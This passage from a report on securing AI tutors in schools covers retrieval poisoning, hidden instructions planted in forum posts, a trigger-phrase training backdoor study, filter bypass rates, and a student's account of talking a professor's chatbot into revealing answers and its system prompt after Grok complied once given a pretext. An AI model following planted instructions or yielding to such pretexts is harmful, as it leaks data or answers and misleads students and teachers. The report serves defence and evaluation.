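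The ToxicRAG stores look more like a school's, but only in size. The researchers put the planted texts for all 100 target questions in the same store, so nearly half the texts in the smallest one were false. The results also varied. Against Llama-3-8B on one set of questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main test but 71% in a later test with apparently the same settings.

### When the model resists a false passage

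Repeating correct information across several passages can protect a model well against an ordinary mistake in another passage, but much less against a false claim to authority. *One Shot Dominance* tested this on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval. Plain false passages misled GPT-4o 17.9% of the time when half of the passages were correct, and 2.5% of the time when three quarters were. Adding invented endorsements and dates to the same false passages raised these rates to 55.5% and 46.1%.

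Three rounds of related discussion before the question also reduced AuthChain's success on GPT-3.5, from 74–90% to 54–61%, perhaps because those rounds contained evidence for the correct answer. Most questions to a tutor come in the middle of a conversation, so the lower range is probably the better estimate for tutors. Rewording the question had little effect on the attack's success.

### A false formula in the class notes

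Suppose a physics tutor has a library of 200 passages and retrieves the three most similar to each question. A student asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 m/s. The correct formula, ½*mv*², gives 9 joules. Someone has added a note to the shared folder, and it gives the formula as *mv*², so the answer comes out as 18 joules. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Passage | Score | What it says | Retrieved? |
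|---|---|---|---|
| Shared revision note | 0.91 | Energy is *mv*² | Yes |
| Textbook on kinetic energy | 0.87 | Energy is ½*mv*² | Yes |
| Lab sheet | 0.79 | How to measure a trolley's speed | Yes |
| Textbook on potential energy | 0.62 | Energy depends on height | No |

The note satisfies the retrieval condition. The model will probably still answer 9 joules, because the textbook contradicts the note and the correct formula is common in training data. But if the note also states that the exam board changed the formula this year, the AuthChain results suggest that the model is much more likely to use the note's formula.

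The tutor is more vulnerable on facts specific to the course. For example, if only the lab sheet gives the stiffness of the springs in the school's lab, the model can't check that number against anything it learned in training, so someone who edits the sheet could give the whole class the wrong result.

The tutor's instructions can make this worse. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* shows that a suitable system prompt can make a model keep to the course content when a student doubts it. That helps when the student is mistaken, but with the false note in the library, the tutor might tell a student who correctly points out the missing half that she is wrong. If an automatic marker uses the same library, it might also accept 18 joules, and the class's marks would not reveal the error.

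### When the planted text is an instruction

A false formula works only if the model accepts it as true, and fact-checking might catch it. Fact-checking won't catch a hidden instruction to add a link to every reply, which works if the model follows it. A filter that looks for commands might catch that instruction but miss the formula.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as a mismatch of authority, in which someone's content influences a system they have no right to direct. The attacker doesn't have to be present when this happens. A student could plant an instruction in September that has no effect until a teacher asks about a particular topic in November.

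*POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies planted text that leaves the answer correct but makes the model recommend the attacker's website. A student has little reason to distrust a link at the end of a good explanation, and the link could lead to a fake school login page. The attacker doesn't need to know what students will ask but does need access to a retrieval model to refine the text. The planted documents made up 0.5% of the document store, which would be 5,000 documents in a store of a million but only one in a course library of 200.

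The possible harm depends on what the tutor can do.

| What the tutor can do | What a planted instruction could cause |
|---|---|
| Reply only | A misleading answer or a link to a fake login page |
| Read student records | A reply that reveals one student's details to another |
| Send messages | A message that sends records to an outsider, or the fake link to the whole class |
| Change marks | A higher mark for the attacker or a lower one for a classmate |

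Suppose a teacher asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's forum posts, and one post contains an instruction hidden in white type. The student who wrote it can't open the gradebook, but the assistant can because it runs under the teacher's account. If the assistant follows the instruction, the student can use the teacher's permissions without knowing her password.

### Flaws in Moodle and Canvas

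INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67849* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Moodle, another learning management system. Moodle didn't properly clean the AI's replies before putting them on web pages, so an attacker could add a malicious script that would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. In this attack, called cross-site scripting, the script could steal the session that keeps a viewer logged in and let the attacker act as her.

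Vulners' *Moodle Prompt Injection Vulnerability (MSA-25-0053)* (2025) classifies a flaw in Moodle as prompt injection. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-67849* (2026), it affected Moodle 4.5 before version 4.5.8 and Moodle 5.0 before version 5.0.4. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of it as of February 4, 2026.

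Lutra Security rates the flaw's severity 7.3 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2025-67849* (2026) rates it 6.1. The higher score is based on an attacker who needs a basic account and can do serious damage, and the lower one on an attacker who needs no account but can do less. To prevent this kind of flaw, the platform has to treat the model's reply as untrusted text and remove any scripts before displaying it. This works even if the model can't resist attack.

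Attackers used cross-site scripting against Canvas in April 2026, with no reported role for AI. *Instructure Canvas Breach*, an account by the security vendor FortifyData, says the attackers got administrative access through flaws in free teacher accounts and took messages, email addresses and enrolment data from nearly 9,000 institutions. Instructure, which makes Canvas, marked the incident as resolved on May 6, but the attackers returned the next day through the same flaw.

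Penligent's *Canvas cyber security incident*, also from a vendor, explains that the damage from such a breach can spread to connected tools through API tokens, the keys that programs use to log in to each other. A tutor connected to Canvas has such a token, and anyone who steals it gets the tutor's access without tricking the model.

Instructure also launched IgniteAI Agent, an AI agent for teachers, in March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Instructure Launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas LMS* reports that the agent can review discussions, build course modules and change due dates. Instructure's announcement, reposted by SHRM as *Instructure Launches IgniteAI to Simplify and Seamlessly Transform AI Integration in Education*, adds that other companies can connect their own agents to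 it. Like the assistant in the forum example, IgniteAI Agent therefore reads students' writing and can change a course. That doesn't mean a forum post can control it, but a school should ask Instructure for injection test results before turning it on.

The measured success rates come from agents outside education. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks in which planted instructions succeeded more than 60% of the time on leading models that could use several tools. It also describes a flaw in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot that let text in project files make it run an attacker's commands during routine work. A programming tutor that opens students' projects and can run commands would face a similar risk. The 60% figure isn't a good estimate for a tutor built on a current model, since Claude Opus 5 resisted every injection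 in Anthropic's browser tests.

### Poisoned training data

Poisoning the retrieval store leaves the model itself unchanged, as Lu and colleagues point out, so a school can fix the problem by deleting the poisoned passage. Poisoned training data changes the model's parameters, so the school can't remove the effect by editing its course materials.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many documents an attacker would need to add to a model's training text to change its behavior. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents to the training text in which a rare trigger phrase came before gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.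 For the largest model, the 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably.

The result suggests that attackers don't need to control a fixed share of the training data. But it doesn't show that 250 web pages could teach a model the wrong formula for kinetic energy. The trigger phrase was rare, so nothing else in the training data contradicted what the model learned about it, whereas the correct formula appears in many places. The experiment also used models with at most 13 billion parameters and tested only a harmless behaviour. Larger models, or more complex behaviours such as ignoring safety rules, might require more documents.

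The attacker must also get his documents into the training data, which most students cannot do for a large commercial model. The small datasets suppliers use for fine-tuning may be easier to reach, and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples was enough to remove most refusals from two small models. A supplier that fine-tunes on students' conversations or ratings should check that data first.

### Controlling and labelling the library

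The most effective defence is to stop attackers from writing to the store. A school can still use its forum if the application adds only staff-approved answers. RAGMan kept project descriptions and forum posts in separate databases. An operator with a similar design could search the posts only when the official material doesn't answer the question.

Staff can miss errors, especially omissions in long documents. They should at least review the text the model will read, with any hidden words made visible, as they should for submitted work. *One Shot Dominance* tested only public sources such as Wikipedia, so its success rates don't show how well the attack would work against a private library with strict checks.

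The application should also record who added each passage, when, and who approved it. This information has to come from the upload system, because anyone can write a false author's name in the passage. If a note cites the exam board but the record shows that a student uploaded it last night, a teacher knows to check it. When a school discovers that a staff login was stolen, it can also use the record to find everything that account added.

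Provenance can conflict with privacy. Ma and colleagues had good reason to remove names from forum posts, but a post with no link to its author is hard to investigate. The school could give each post a code and keep the list matching codes to names where the tutor can't read it.

### Filtering retrieved passages

A filter can check passages after retrieval and before the model reads them. In FilterRAG, from Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small model first answers the question from each passage alone. The filter then calculates

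density = uses of words related to the question or that answer / number of different words in the passage

The filter discards passages that score 0.2 or more, because planted texts tend to pack the question and answer into a small space. If a false physics note has 20 different words and uses related words 9 times, it scores 9/20, or 0.45, and the filter discards it. A textbook passage with 200 different words and 30 uses of related words scores 30/200, or 0.15, and stays.

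The filter cut the success of PoisonedRAG attacks on GPT-4o sharply.

| Question set | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, with filter | Correct answers, with filter | Correct answers, unpoisoned store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93% | 9% | 82% | 91% |
| MS-MARCO | 83% | 8% | 84% | 87% |
| Natural Questions | 86% | 3% | 77% | 83% |

Even with an unpoisoned store, between 2% and 9% of replies contained the false answer, so poisoning explains little of the attack's remaining success rate. The filter's main drawback was that it discarded genuine passages. A version that uses a trained classifier discarded fewer of them and raised the share of correct answers on HotpotQA to 90%.

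But the filter detects a style of writing, not whether a passage is true. A correct revision note worded the same way would also score about 0.45. Forum posts could have this problem too, because they often repeat a question and then answer it. Edemacu and colleagues tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, and always gave it two planted and two genuine passages. AuthChain's texts read more naturally, so they may be harder to detect.

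*One Shot Dominance* tested AuthChain against two other defences. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages support its answer, and AstuteRAG compares the passages with information the model learned in training. On GPT-4o, they reduced AuthChain's success rate from 81–88% to 23–40%. AstuteRAG's comparison should help a tutor reject a false claim about kinetic energy, but not one about the stiffness of the school's springs, because that wouldn't be in its training data.

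Hidden instructions need different checks. Maiorano suggests removing instructions from retrieved passages and checking where uploads came from. The markers his tutor puts around outside text also give partial protection, but he didn't test them against indirect injection.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When someone reports a wrong answer, the operator has to find the passage that caused it. RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?*, does this in three steps:

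1. It takes passages in order of similarity to the question, five at a time, and has a model answer from each group. It stops once enough groups no longer produce the wrong answer.
2. It scores each passage it has examined on its similarity to the question, its relevance in meaning and how much it pushes a model towards the wrong answer. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them.
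3. It splits the passages into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as planted.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGOrigin with GPT-4o mini on nine attacks and five sets of questions. The attacks succeeded 69–100% of the time before the team removed the passages that RAGOrigin identified, and 0–1% of the time afterward. The method wrongly flagged at most 3% of the genuine passages it examined. Each trace took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

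The team tested only wrong answers that it knew were due to poisoning. If the model simply made a mistake, splitting the passages into two groups could put the blame on a genuine passage. In the main tests, the team also assumed that reports were honest, but a student could report a correct answer as wrong to get a good passage removed. A person should therefore read the flagged passages before deleting them.

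Tracing also can't begin until someone notices the error. A student new to kinetic energy has no reason to doubt 18 joules. Her teacher is more likely to notice, especially if half the class makes the same mistake.

### Permissions for connected accounts

Some harmful instructions will get through, so the operator should limit what the tutor can do. A homework tutor doesn't need access to the gradebook. If it needs a student's record, the server should return only the logged-in student's record, whatever the model requests. The tutor's API token should cover only the functions it uses and should expire, so that a stolen token is less useful.

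IgniteAI Agent already has one such limit. AI Productivity's *Canvas Launches IgniteAI Agent for Faculty, Deliberately Blocks AI Grading* reports that Instructure blocks the agent from grading, although it can write feedback. If the platform enforces this limit outside the model, a planted instruction can't make the agent enter a mark.

An assistant that needs to both read student work and act on it is harder to protect. The operator can divide the job between two models. For example, one reads students' forum posts and summarizes them but can't use any tools, and the other can send messages but never reads the posts. An instruction planted in a post can still distort the summary, so the second model shouldn't act on the summary without a teacher's approval.

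Approval is only useful if the teacher can see what she is approving. If the assistant asks to "send 30 feedback messages", she can't tell whether one is going to the wrong person, so the request should list each recipient and the full text of each message. She may still approve the list without reading it at the end of a long day, so it is safer not to give the assistant permissions it rarely needs.

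## Choosing filters and counting their cost

Limiting a tutor's permissions reduces the harm an attack can do, while a filter on the student's message or the tutor's reply is meant to stop the attack itself. A filter's bypass rate is the share of attacks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages it blocks. A filter that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero, so a school needs both figures to judge one.

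### Four layers around a programming tutor

Maiorano built a filter for his programming tutor and compared it with two general-purpose filters. His has four layers:

1. The application compares the message with 30 text patterns. Some match common attack phrasing in English or Portuguese, and others match requests for a complete solution.
2. It puts the student's code between markers, removes invisible control characters and limits the length. It blocks text that tries to break out of the markers.
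3. Once the model has replied, it checks that the reply has the required structure and contains no web scripts.
4. It also watches the whole session. If a student triggers several blocks in a row or sends messages very fast, it can slow the student down or flag the session for review.

The test set has 369 attacks and 111 legitimate questions, such as requests for a hint or for help with a bug. All of them are synthetic, written with a language model's help and then checked by hand. The table shows how many attacks from each family got past the layered filter.

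| Attack family | What the student does | Bypass, English | Bypass, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Tells the tutor to drop its rules | 0% | 56% |
| Role hijacking | Gives the tutor an identity without those rules | 0% | 100% |
| Format bypass | Asks for the solution in a form the filter may not recognise | 0% | 43% |
| Multi-turn escalation | Works up to the request gradually | 52% | 100% |
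| Prompt exfiltration | Asks for the tutor's hidden instructions | 53% | 100% |
| Obfuscation | Disguises the wording | 60% | 42% |
| All attacks | | 25% | 74% |

The filter did much worse in Portuguese than in English, partly because about a third of the Portuguese attack phrasings had no matching pattern. Out of 20 attacks, about 5 would get through in English and 15 in Portuguese. Maiorano designed the tutor for Brazilian institutions, so the Portuguese figure matters more for his users.

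### Comparing the three filters

Prompt Guard, from Meta, is a small guard model that scores each message between 0 and 1. The application blocks messages that score above a threshold. NeMo Guardrails, from Nvidia, is a toolkit for building filters, and in this test it used GPT-4.1 to judge each message. Maiorano tried several settings of both.

| Filter | Bypass rate | False positive rate | Average delay |
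|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns only | 69.65% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| All four layers | 46.34% | 0% | 2.5 ms |
| Prompt Guard, main setting | 38.48% | 3.60% | 74 ms |
| Prompt Guard, higher threshold (0.05) | 40.7% | 0% | About 74 ms |
| NeMo Guardrails, main setting | 0% | 16.22% | About 1.5 s |
| NeMo Guardrails, permissive setting | 2.4% | 0% | About 1.7 s |

In the paper's own results, Prompt Guard with the higher threshold let through fewer attacks than the layered filter and blocked no legitimate questions. This contradicts the paper's claim that Prompt Guard can't match the layered filter's bypass rate without blocking legitimate questions. The layered filter's advantages are speed and price. NeMo in its main setting cost $12.50 per 1,000 messages, so a school whose students send 10,000 messages a day would pay $125 a day.

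The permissive NeMo setting looks best if students can wait nearly two seconds longer. But the zeros in the false positive column are uncertain, because with no errors in 111 questions, the true rate could still be nearly 2.7% at 95% confidence. The two looser settings also have an advantage over settings chosen in advance, because they were picked for their results on those same 111 questions. Maiorano chose Prompt Guard's main threshold on a separate sample, aiming for a false positive rate of at most 1%, and Prompt Guard then blocked 4 of the 111 questions.

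### What the rates mean for 1,000 messages

Suppose students send a tutor 1,000 messages and 20 of them are attacks. The next table applies the measured rates to the 20 attacks and the 980 legitimate messages.

| Filter | Attacks let through | Legitimate messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt Guard, main setting | 8 | 35 | 26% |
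| NeMo Guardrails, main setting | 0 | 159 | 11% |

If the layered filter's true false positive rate were 2.7%, it would block 26 legitimate messages, and only 29% of the messages it blocked would be attacks.

The last column is the filter's precision. If *a* is the share of messages that are attacks, *r* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

precision = *ar* / [*ar* + (1 − *a*)*f*]

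Precision depends heavily on *a*, the share of messages that are attacks. In the test set, where 77% of messages were attacks, 98% of the messages Prompt Guard blocked were attacks. At a school where 2% of messages are attacks, 26% of the messages it blocked would be attacks, and at one where 0.1% are, less than 2% would be. Few schools know their own share. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against deception generally, recommends stating the assumed share and reporting precision over a plausible range.

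Other filters would also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained two filters that had F1 scores above 0.98 out of 1 in an ordinary test. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, only 4% to 7% of these filters' alarms would be real. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.88 that would give about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of cases were attacks.

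A student's chance of being wrongly blocked at least once also grows with each question, even if the false positive rate is only a few per cent. If errors are independent, a student who asks 20 legitimate questions has about a 52% chance of at least one block from Prompt Guard at its main setting and a 97% chance from NeMo. *PromptShield* (2025), a paper on filters for practical use, says it is unlikely that any model provider would want a filter that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

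The students who most need help may get more than their share of these blocks. Maiorano wrote his test questions in the voices of five kinds of user. NeMo blocked 11 of the 41 legitimate questions from beginners and people changing careers, but only 1 of the 22 from a user who also tried sophisticated attacks. The numbers are small, but a school should check whether its own filter also blocks beginners more often.

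### Harmless messages that resemble attacks

A computing student may ask what prompt injection is or how a system prompt works. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 harmless messages like these, some from public collections and some they wrote themselves. A simple pattern matcher blocked 23% of them but caught under 4% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Prompt Guard 2, the version that Maiorano used, blocked 15% of the harmless messages. At the same default threshold, it blocked none of his 111 programming questions.

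These messages are meant to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how many questions a filter would block in a normal class, though they could be fairly close in a unit on computer security.

Retraining helped less than it first appeared to. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples about security to the training data of one of their filters. The filter's false positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on messages they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on messages from public collections. It had learned to recognise harmless messages in the researchers' style. A supplier that tests its filter only on examples it wrote could easily miss this problem.

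Formatting can cause false alarms too. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen filters on text that an agent reads from its tools. One, PIGuard, gave the highest possible attack score to a message confirming a password change. It also blocked 25% of harmless software documentation, but only 6% once Liu removed the formatting code. A programming tutor could try removing formatting code from students' files, although Liu found that this didn't make PIGuard good at catching attacks.

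### When an attack gets past the filter

Other safeguards can still stop an attack that gets past the filter. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that passed his layered filter to a tutor built on GPT-4.1. The model provider's filter stopped 71, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no full or partial solutions, but it looked for patterns in the replies and could have missed subtle leaks.

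That reflects well on the tutor but makes the filter harder to assess. The study's baseline assumes that every attack would succeed without a filter. But if the tutor refused all 100 attacks that reached it, it might also have refused the 198 that the filter blocked. The study didn't run those attacks without the filter, so it can't show that the filter prevented any leaks.

The test was also easy because each attack was a single message, whereas many of the leaks in Zhao and colleagues' experiments came only after several turns. Maiorano's session layer is meant for students who keep trying, but these attacks never activated it, so nobody knows how many persistent students it would stop or how many merely confused ones it would slow down.

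*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested live models with attacks that filters had missed, and found that the filters let through most of the attacks that succeeded. A school should therefore measure how often attacks get an answer from the complete system, with the filter on and off.

### Filtering the message or the reply

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested filters against nine attacks meant to get harmful content from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024. They ran three of the filters in two versions, one that checks the user's message and one that checks the model's reply. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time on average.

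| Filter | Attacks that passed the message check | Attack success, message check | Attack success, reply check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 70% | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 28% | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Llama Guard's message check blocked 30% of the attacks but lowered their success rate by only one percentage point, presumably because most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway.

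The two versions of each filter gave similar protection. Checking the reply took longer because the filter has to wait for the model to finish, but it blocked fewer legitimate requests with all three filters. This is probably because a harmless question that sounds dangerous usually gets a harmless reply.

None of the filters worked well against an attacker who adapted over several turns. These attacks succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 95% to 96% with the three reply checks.

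These filters screen for harmful content, so they would miss most leaked homework answers. To catch those, a tutor needs a check that searches its replies for the answer, like the checker paired with a rewriter in the leakage tests.

### Why fixed test sets flatter a defence

Most of these results come from fixed lists of attacks. A filter may do well on such a list because its developers trained it on similar text. In Liu's tests, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one public collection and 2% of those in another, with its threshold set both times to block 1% of harmless text. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from the first collection. In Li and colleagues' study, PIGuard was the best guard model for marking, but that result is weak evidence of how it would do on chat messages.

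Real attackers can also change their approach when one fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

Two of these defences make the model's real task clearer, and one of them does so by marking off part of the input, much as Maiorano's second layer does. Attack success rates were as low as 1% on a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

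Four of the 12 defenses were filters. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Prompt Guard, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful messages looked like ordinary text, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many more harmless messages. Adding more filters didn't solve the problem.

Most students' attacks are much weaker than the automated ones, which used a lot of computing and received the filter's score after each attempt. A student learns only whether the tutor blocked the message. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attempts, which probably include most of what students type.

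But the team also ran a competition with more than 500 people. On a selected set of tasks, the participants collectively beat every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A large school has more than 500 students, and only one of them has to find a message that works and share it. A low bypass rate on a fixed list is therefore best read as an estimate for the first week, before students start sharing what works.

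### A procedure for choosing

A school can choose a filter in five steps:

1. Run the attacks on the tutor without a filter and record which ones get an answer. If none do, even over many turns, a filter would add only cost.
2. Collect legitimate messages from real students in every language they use. Include frustrated requests and, for computing classes, questions about security. To show at the 95% level that the false positive rate is below 1%, the school needs about 300 messages with no errors.
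3. Decide the highest acceptable false positive rate before looking at any bypass rates.
4. Among the filters that meet this limit, compare how often attacks succeed against the whole system, then compare delay and price.
5. Describe the chosen filter to a few willing students or staff, and let them spend an afternoon trying to beat it.

Comparing the harm of a leaked answer with that of a blocked question helps with the third step. In the example with 1,000 messages, NeMo's main setting stops about 9 more attacks than the layered filter but also blocks 159 more legitimate messages. If every attack that passes the filter gets an answer, NeMo is the better choice only if a leaked answer is at least 17 times as bad as a blocked question (159 ÷ 9.3). If the tutor refuses nine out of ten of those attacks, a leaked answer has to be about 170 times as bad.

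For open homework help, a strict filter is almost never worth the legitimate questions it blocks. Students who trick the tutor into giving an answer mostly harm themselves, and they could probably get it from another chatbot. A blocked question may come from a student who is stuck late at night with nobody else to ask. The school should choose a setting with almost no false positives, such as the layered filter or Prompt Guard with a high threshold, and rely mainly on the tutor's private reasoning step and a check on its replies. If the tutor uses the mastery rule, a request for a direct answer is sometimes legitimate, so the filter shouldn't block such requests on wording alone.

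When a filter flags a possible attack, the tutor can offer a hint instead of an error message. A student who was really stuck still gets some help, so a false positive does less harm.

A graded exercise is different because a leaked answer is unfair to the rest of the class. The teacher knows the answers in advance, so the reply check can look for them and the main steps leading to them. A slower message filter like NeMo's permissive setting is also reasonable if the school's own tests confirm its low false positive rate. NeMo's main setting is not reasonable, because losing one question in six to the filter also puts a student at an unfair disadvantage. Students also need a way to ask a teacher when the tutor blocks a legitimate question.

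If one leak would invalidate the exercise, the school shouldn't rely on a filter. It can instead turn off the chat and offer hints that the teacher wrote in advance, so that no message can make the tutor output anything else.

With young children, the main danger is a harmful reply, which can follow even an innocent question, so the school should put its strictest filter on the replies. A false positive there does little harm, because the tutor can write another reply and the child waits only a few seconds longer. Since adaptive attacks over several turns got past every reply check in Wang and colleagues' tests, it also makes sense to keep conversations short and limit them to a few activities.

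A filter on the children's messages needs more care. Attacks by young children are probably rare, so most messages it blocks will be innocent, and the tutor shouldn't accuse a child of anything. Some of the blocked messages will be about being hurt or frightened. The application should pass those to an adult, because a child who gets only a refusal may not bring it up again.

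## Monitoring real use and setting requirements for suppliers

Few schools know what share of their students' messages are attacks, but they can make a rough estimate from records of real use. These records also show problems that tests with simulated students can't, such as students ignoring the tutor.

### What Securly counted

The largest set of records comes from Securly, an American company that sells web filtering and monitoring to schools. Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026) covers 1,196,304 chatbot conversations on school devices in 1,312 districts, from December 1, 2025 to February 20, 2026. Most were with general chatbots, mainly ChatGPT (42%) and Gemini (21%), rather than AI tutors.

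Each district sets its own rules, and the system deflects messages that break them, for example by giving general information instead of an answer. About 20% of conversations had at least one deflection. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) described roughly one in five interactions as involving cheating, self-harm, bullying and other problematic behaviour. But 94.6% of the deflected conversations were about getting schoolwork done. The other categories, such as games, sexual content and drugs, made up about 1% of all conversations.

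Asking for an answer is not by itself an attack. Securly's example of a deflected message is a multiple-choice question about Puritanism. A student might paste in such a question to cheat or to check a guess while revising, and may not know that the district forbids it.

Repeated attempts after a deflection start to look like an attack. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* (2026), which extends the data to April 17, reports 2,784,132 deflections in 486,744 conversations, an average of nearly six per conversation. Some of these students were probably rewording a refused request, but others may have been pasting in a worksheet one question at a time, which isn't a jailbreak. The totals don't separate the two.

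Securly has a commercial interest in schools worrying about this, although its chief executive told Klein it was good news that 80% of conversations stayed within the rules. The districts are also Securly's customers, so they don't represent the whole country.

Securly's safety figure is harder to interpret. The company says that about 2% of prompts showed signs of self-harm, violence or bullying, but it seems to have divided 24,174 flagged prompts by the number of conversations. Many conversations contain several prompts, so the true share of prompts could be lower. But prompts could be flagged only in districts with an additional Securly product, so the share in those districts could be higher.

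### Students who hardly used Khanmigo

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, a product built for tutoring that withheld answers and asked guiding questions. They ran a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, with students who were behind in mathematics. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions, while the other grades continued their usual remedial work.

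Students in the chosen grades gained about 1.3 national percentile ranks per term relative to the others. That is similar to what earlier research found for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, possibly because most students seldom used the tutor, Khanmigo, when they made mistakes. Of the 563 students whose messages the researchers could match to exercises in the second year, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

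| What students sent Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Bare answers to its questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort messages, including "idk" and requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages, including jokes, chat and testing the tutor | 9.3% |

Attempts to get around the rules would mostly fall into the last two rows, which make up 22% of messages, many of them harmless. Chalkbeat reported that many students sent off-topic messages or tried to convince Khanmigo to give the correct answers. But bare answers to Khanmigo's own questions were about three times as common as all the low-effort messages combined.

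Most of the time, these students avoided the tutor's questions by not opening a conversation. A school that monitored only attacks would have seen a low leakage rate and missed this.

Khan Academy responded by changing its tutor, Khanmigo. Khan, the organization's founder, writes in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that Khanmigo now prompts students to explain how they reached an answer. Khan Academy had made a smaller change in January 2026, when it opened the chat window by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor. The larger redesign came after the trial, so the trial can't show whether it works.

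### Requests for answers in other tutors

University logs give very different rates, partly because researchers count different things.

| Records | Asked for an answer or solution | Tested the system's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Securly, US schools | About 19% of conversations | Not reported |
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Under 12.6% of messages | Under 9.3% of messages |
| Cybersecurity tutor, Arizona State | 3.5% of messages | Not reported |
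| PeteChat, Purdue | 7.0% of messages | 13.4% of messages |

The Arizona State figures come from *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, which covers 142,526 messages that 309 students learning to break into computers sent to a tutor built on GPT-4o in spring 2025. The 3.5% is a share of messages. Among conversations with four or more student messages, about 19% included at least one request for the full solution. Securly's figure is also 19%, but the match is a coincidence because the definitions differ.

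In *Tutor, Not Solver*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied PeteChat, a programming tutor at Purdue University, before its developers added rules against giving answers. Boundary testing rose to 22% of student messages in homework conversations. But that is only 11 of 50 messages, and the whole study covers 31 conversations, so the results could easily differ in another class.

School systems outside the United States have published less about attacks. The South Australian Department for Education reports that in a trial with more than 10,000 students, 94% of student interactions with its chatbot, EdChat, related to curriculum subjects. This is reassuring about off-topic use, but a request for a finished essay on the causes of the First World War would also count as related to a curriculum subject. EducationHQ reports that the New South Wales chatbot, NSWEduChat, scans messages for attempts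 to bypass its protections, but this does not show how many attempts it catches.

In *LLM Safety in an Educational Context*, Yeo examined five weeks of conversations from Singapore's national learning platform. Students often told the chatbot to do the task for them, sent meaningless messages and used demeaning language towards it. Yeo doesn't give rates for these behaviours, and the 120 conversations that teachers later reviewed were chosen because they were risky and hard to judge.

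### A bypass that a professor invited

Accounts by students who got around a tutor are rare, and the most detailed one in this report describes an invited test. In *I Jailbroke My Professor's Custom ChatGPT*, Choi, a cybersecurity student, describes a chatbot that a professor built to set practice exam questions and reveal each answer only after the student had chosen an option. The professor offered bonus points to anyone who could get the answer before choosing.

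Choi asked another chatbot, Grok, for advice. It refused until Choi explained that this was a school assignment. Choi then persuaded the professor's chatbot to act as a more helpful instructor and got answers in advance. Later, Choi extracted the chatbot's system prompt and reused it to build other practice tools.

This is one person's story, with screenshots but no count of failed attempts. It doesn't show how often students do this without being asked to. It fits the leakage tests, in which inventing a reason for the tutor to give the answer worked better than demanding it. It also shows that a student who doesn't know any techniques can ask a chatbot for some.

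The professor's offer is worth copying. A student who gets points for reporting a weakness has less reason to hide it, and the teacher can fix the tutor before a graded exercise.

### What to log

The UK Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of product safety standards for England, expects products for learners to record both prompts and responses. That is enough to show that a tutor gave away an answer, but often not enough to show why. A useful record also includes:

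- a code for the student, and whether the account belongs to a student or to staff
- the exercise, and whether it counts towards a grade
- the versions of the model, system prompt and filter
- the passages the tutor retrieved
- each decision by a filter or checker
- any action the tutor took, such as opening a student's record
- every change to the tutor's settings, with the account that made it

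Without version numbers in the log, a school can't tell whether a leak came from a new attack or from a recent change of model by the supplier. The log's record of settings can reveal a stolen staff login. The tutor and ordinary staff accounts shouldn't be able to edit the log.

### Which conversations a person should read
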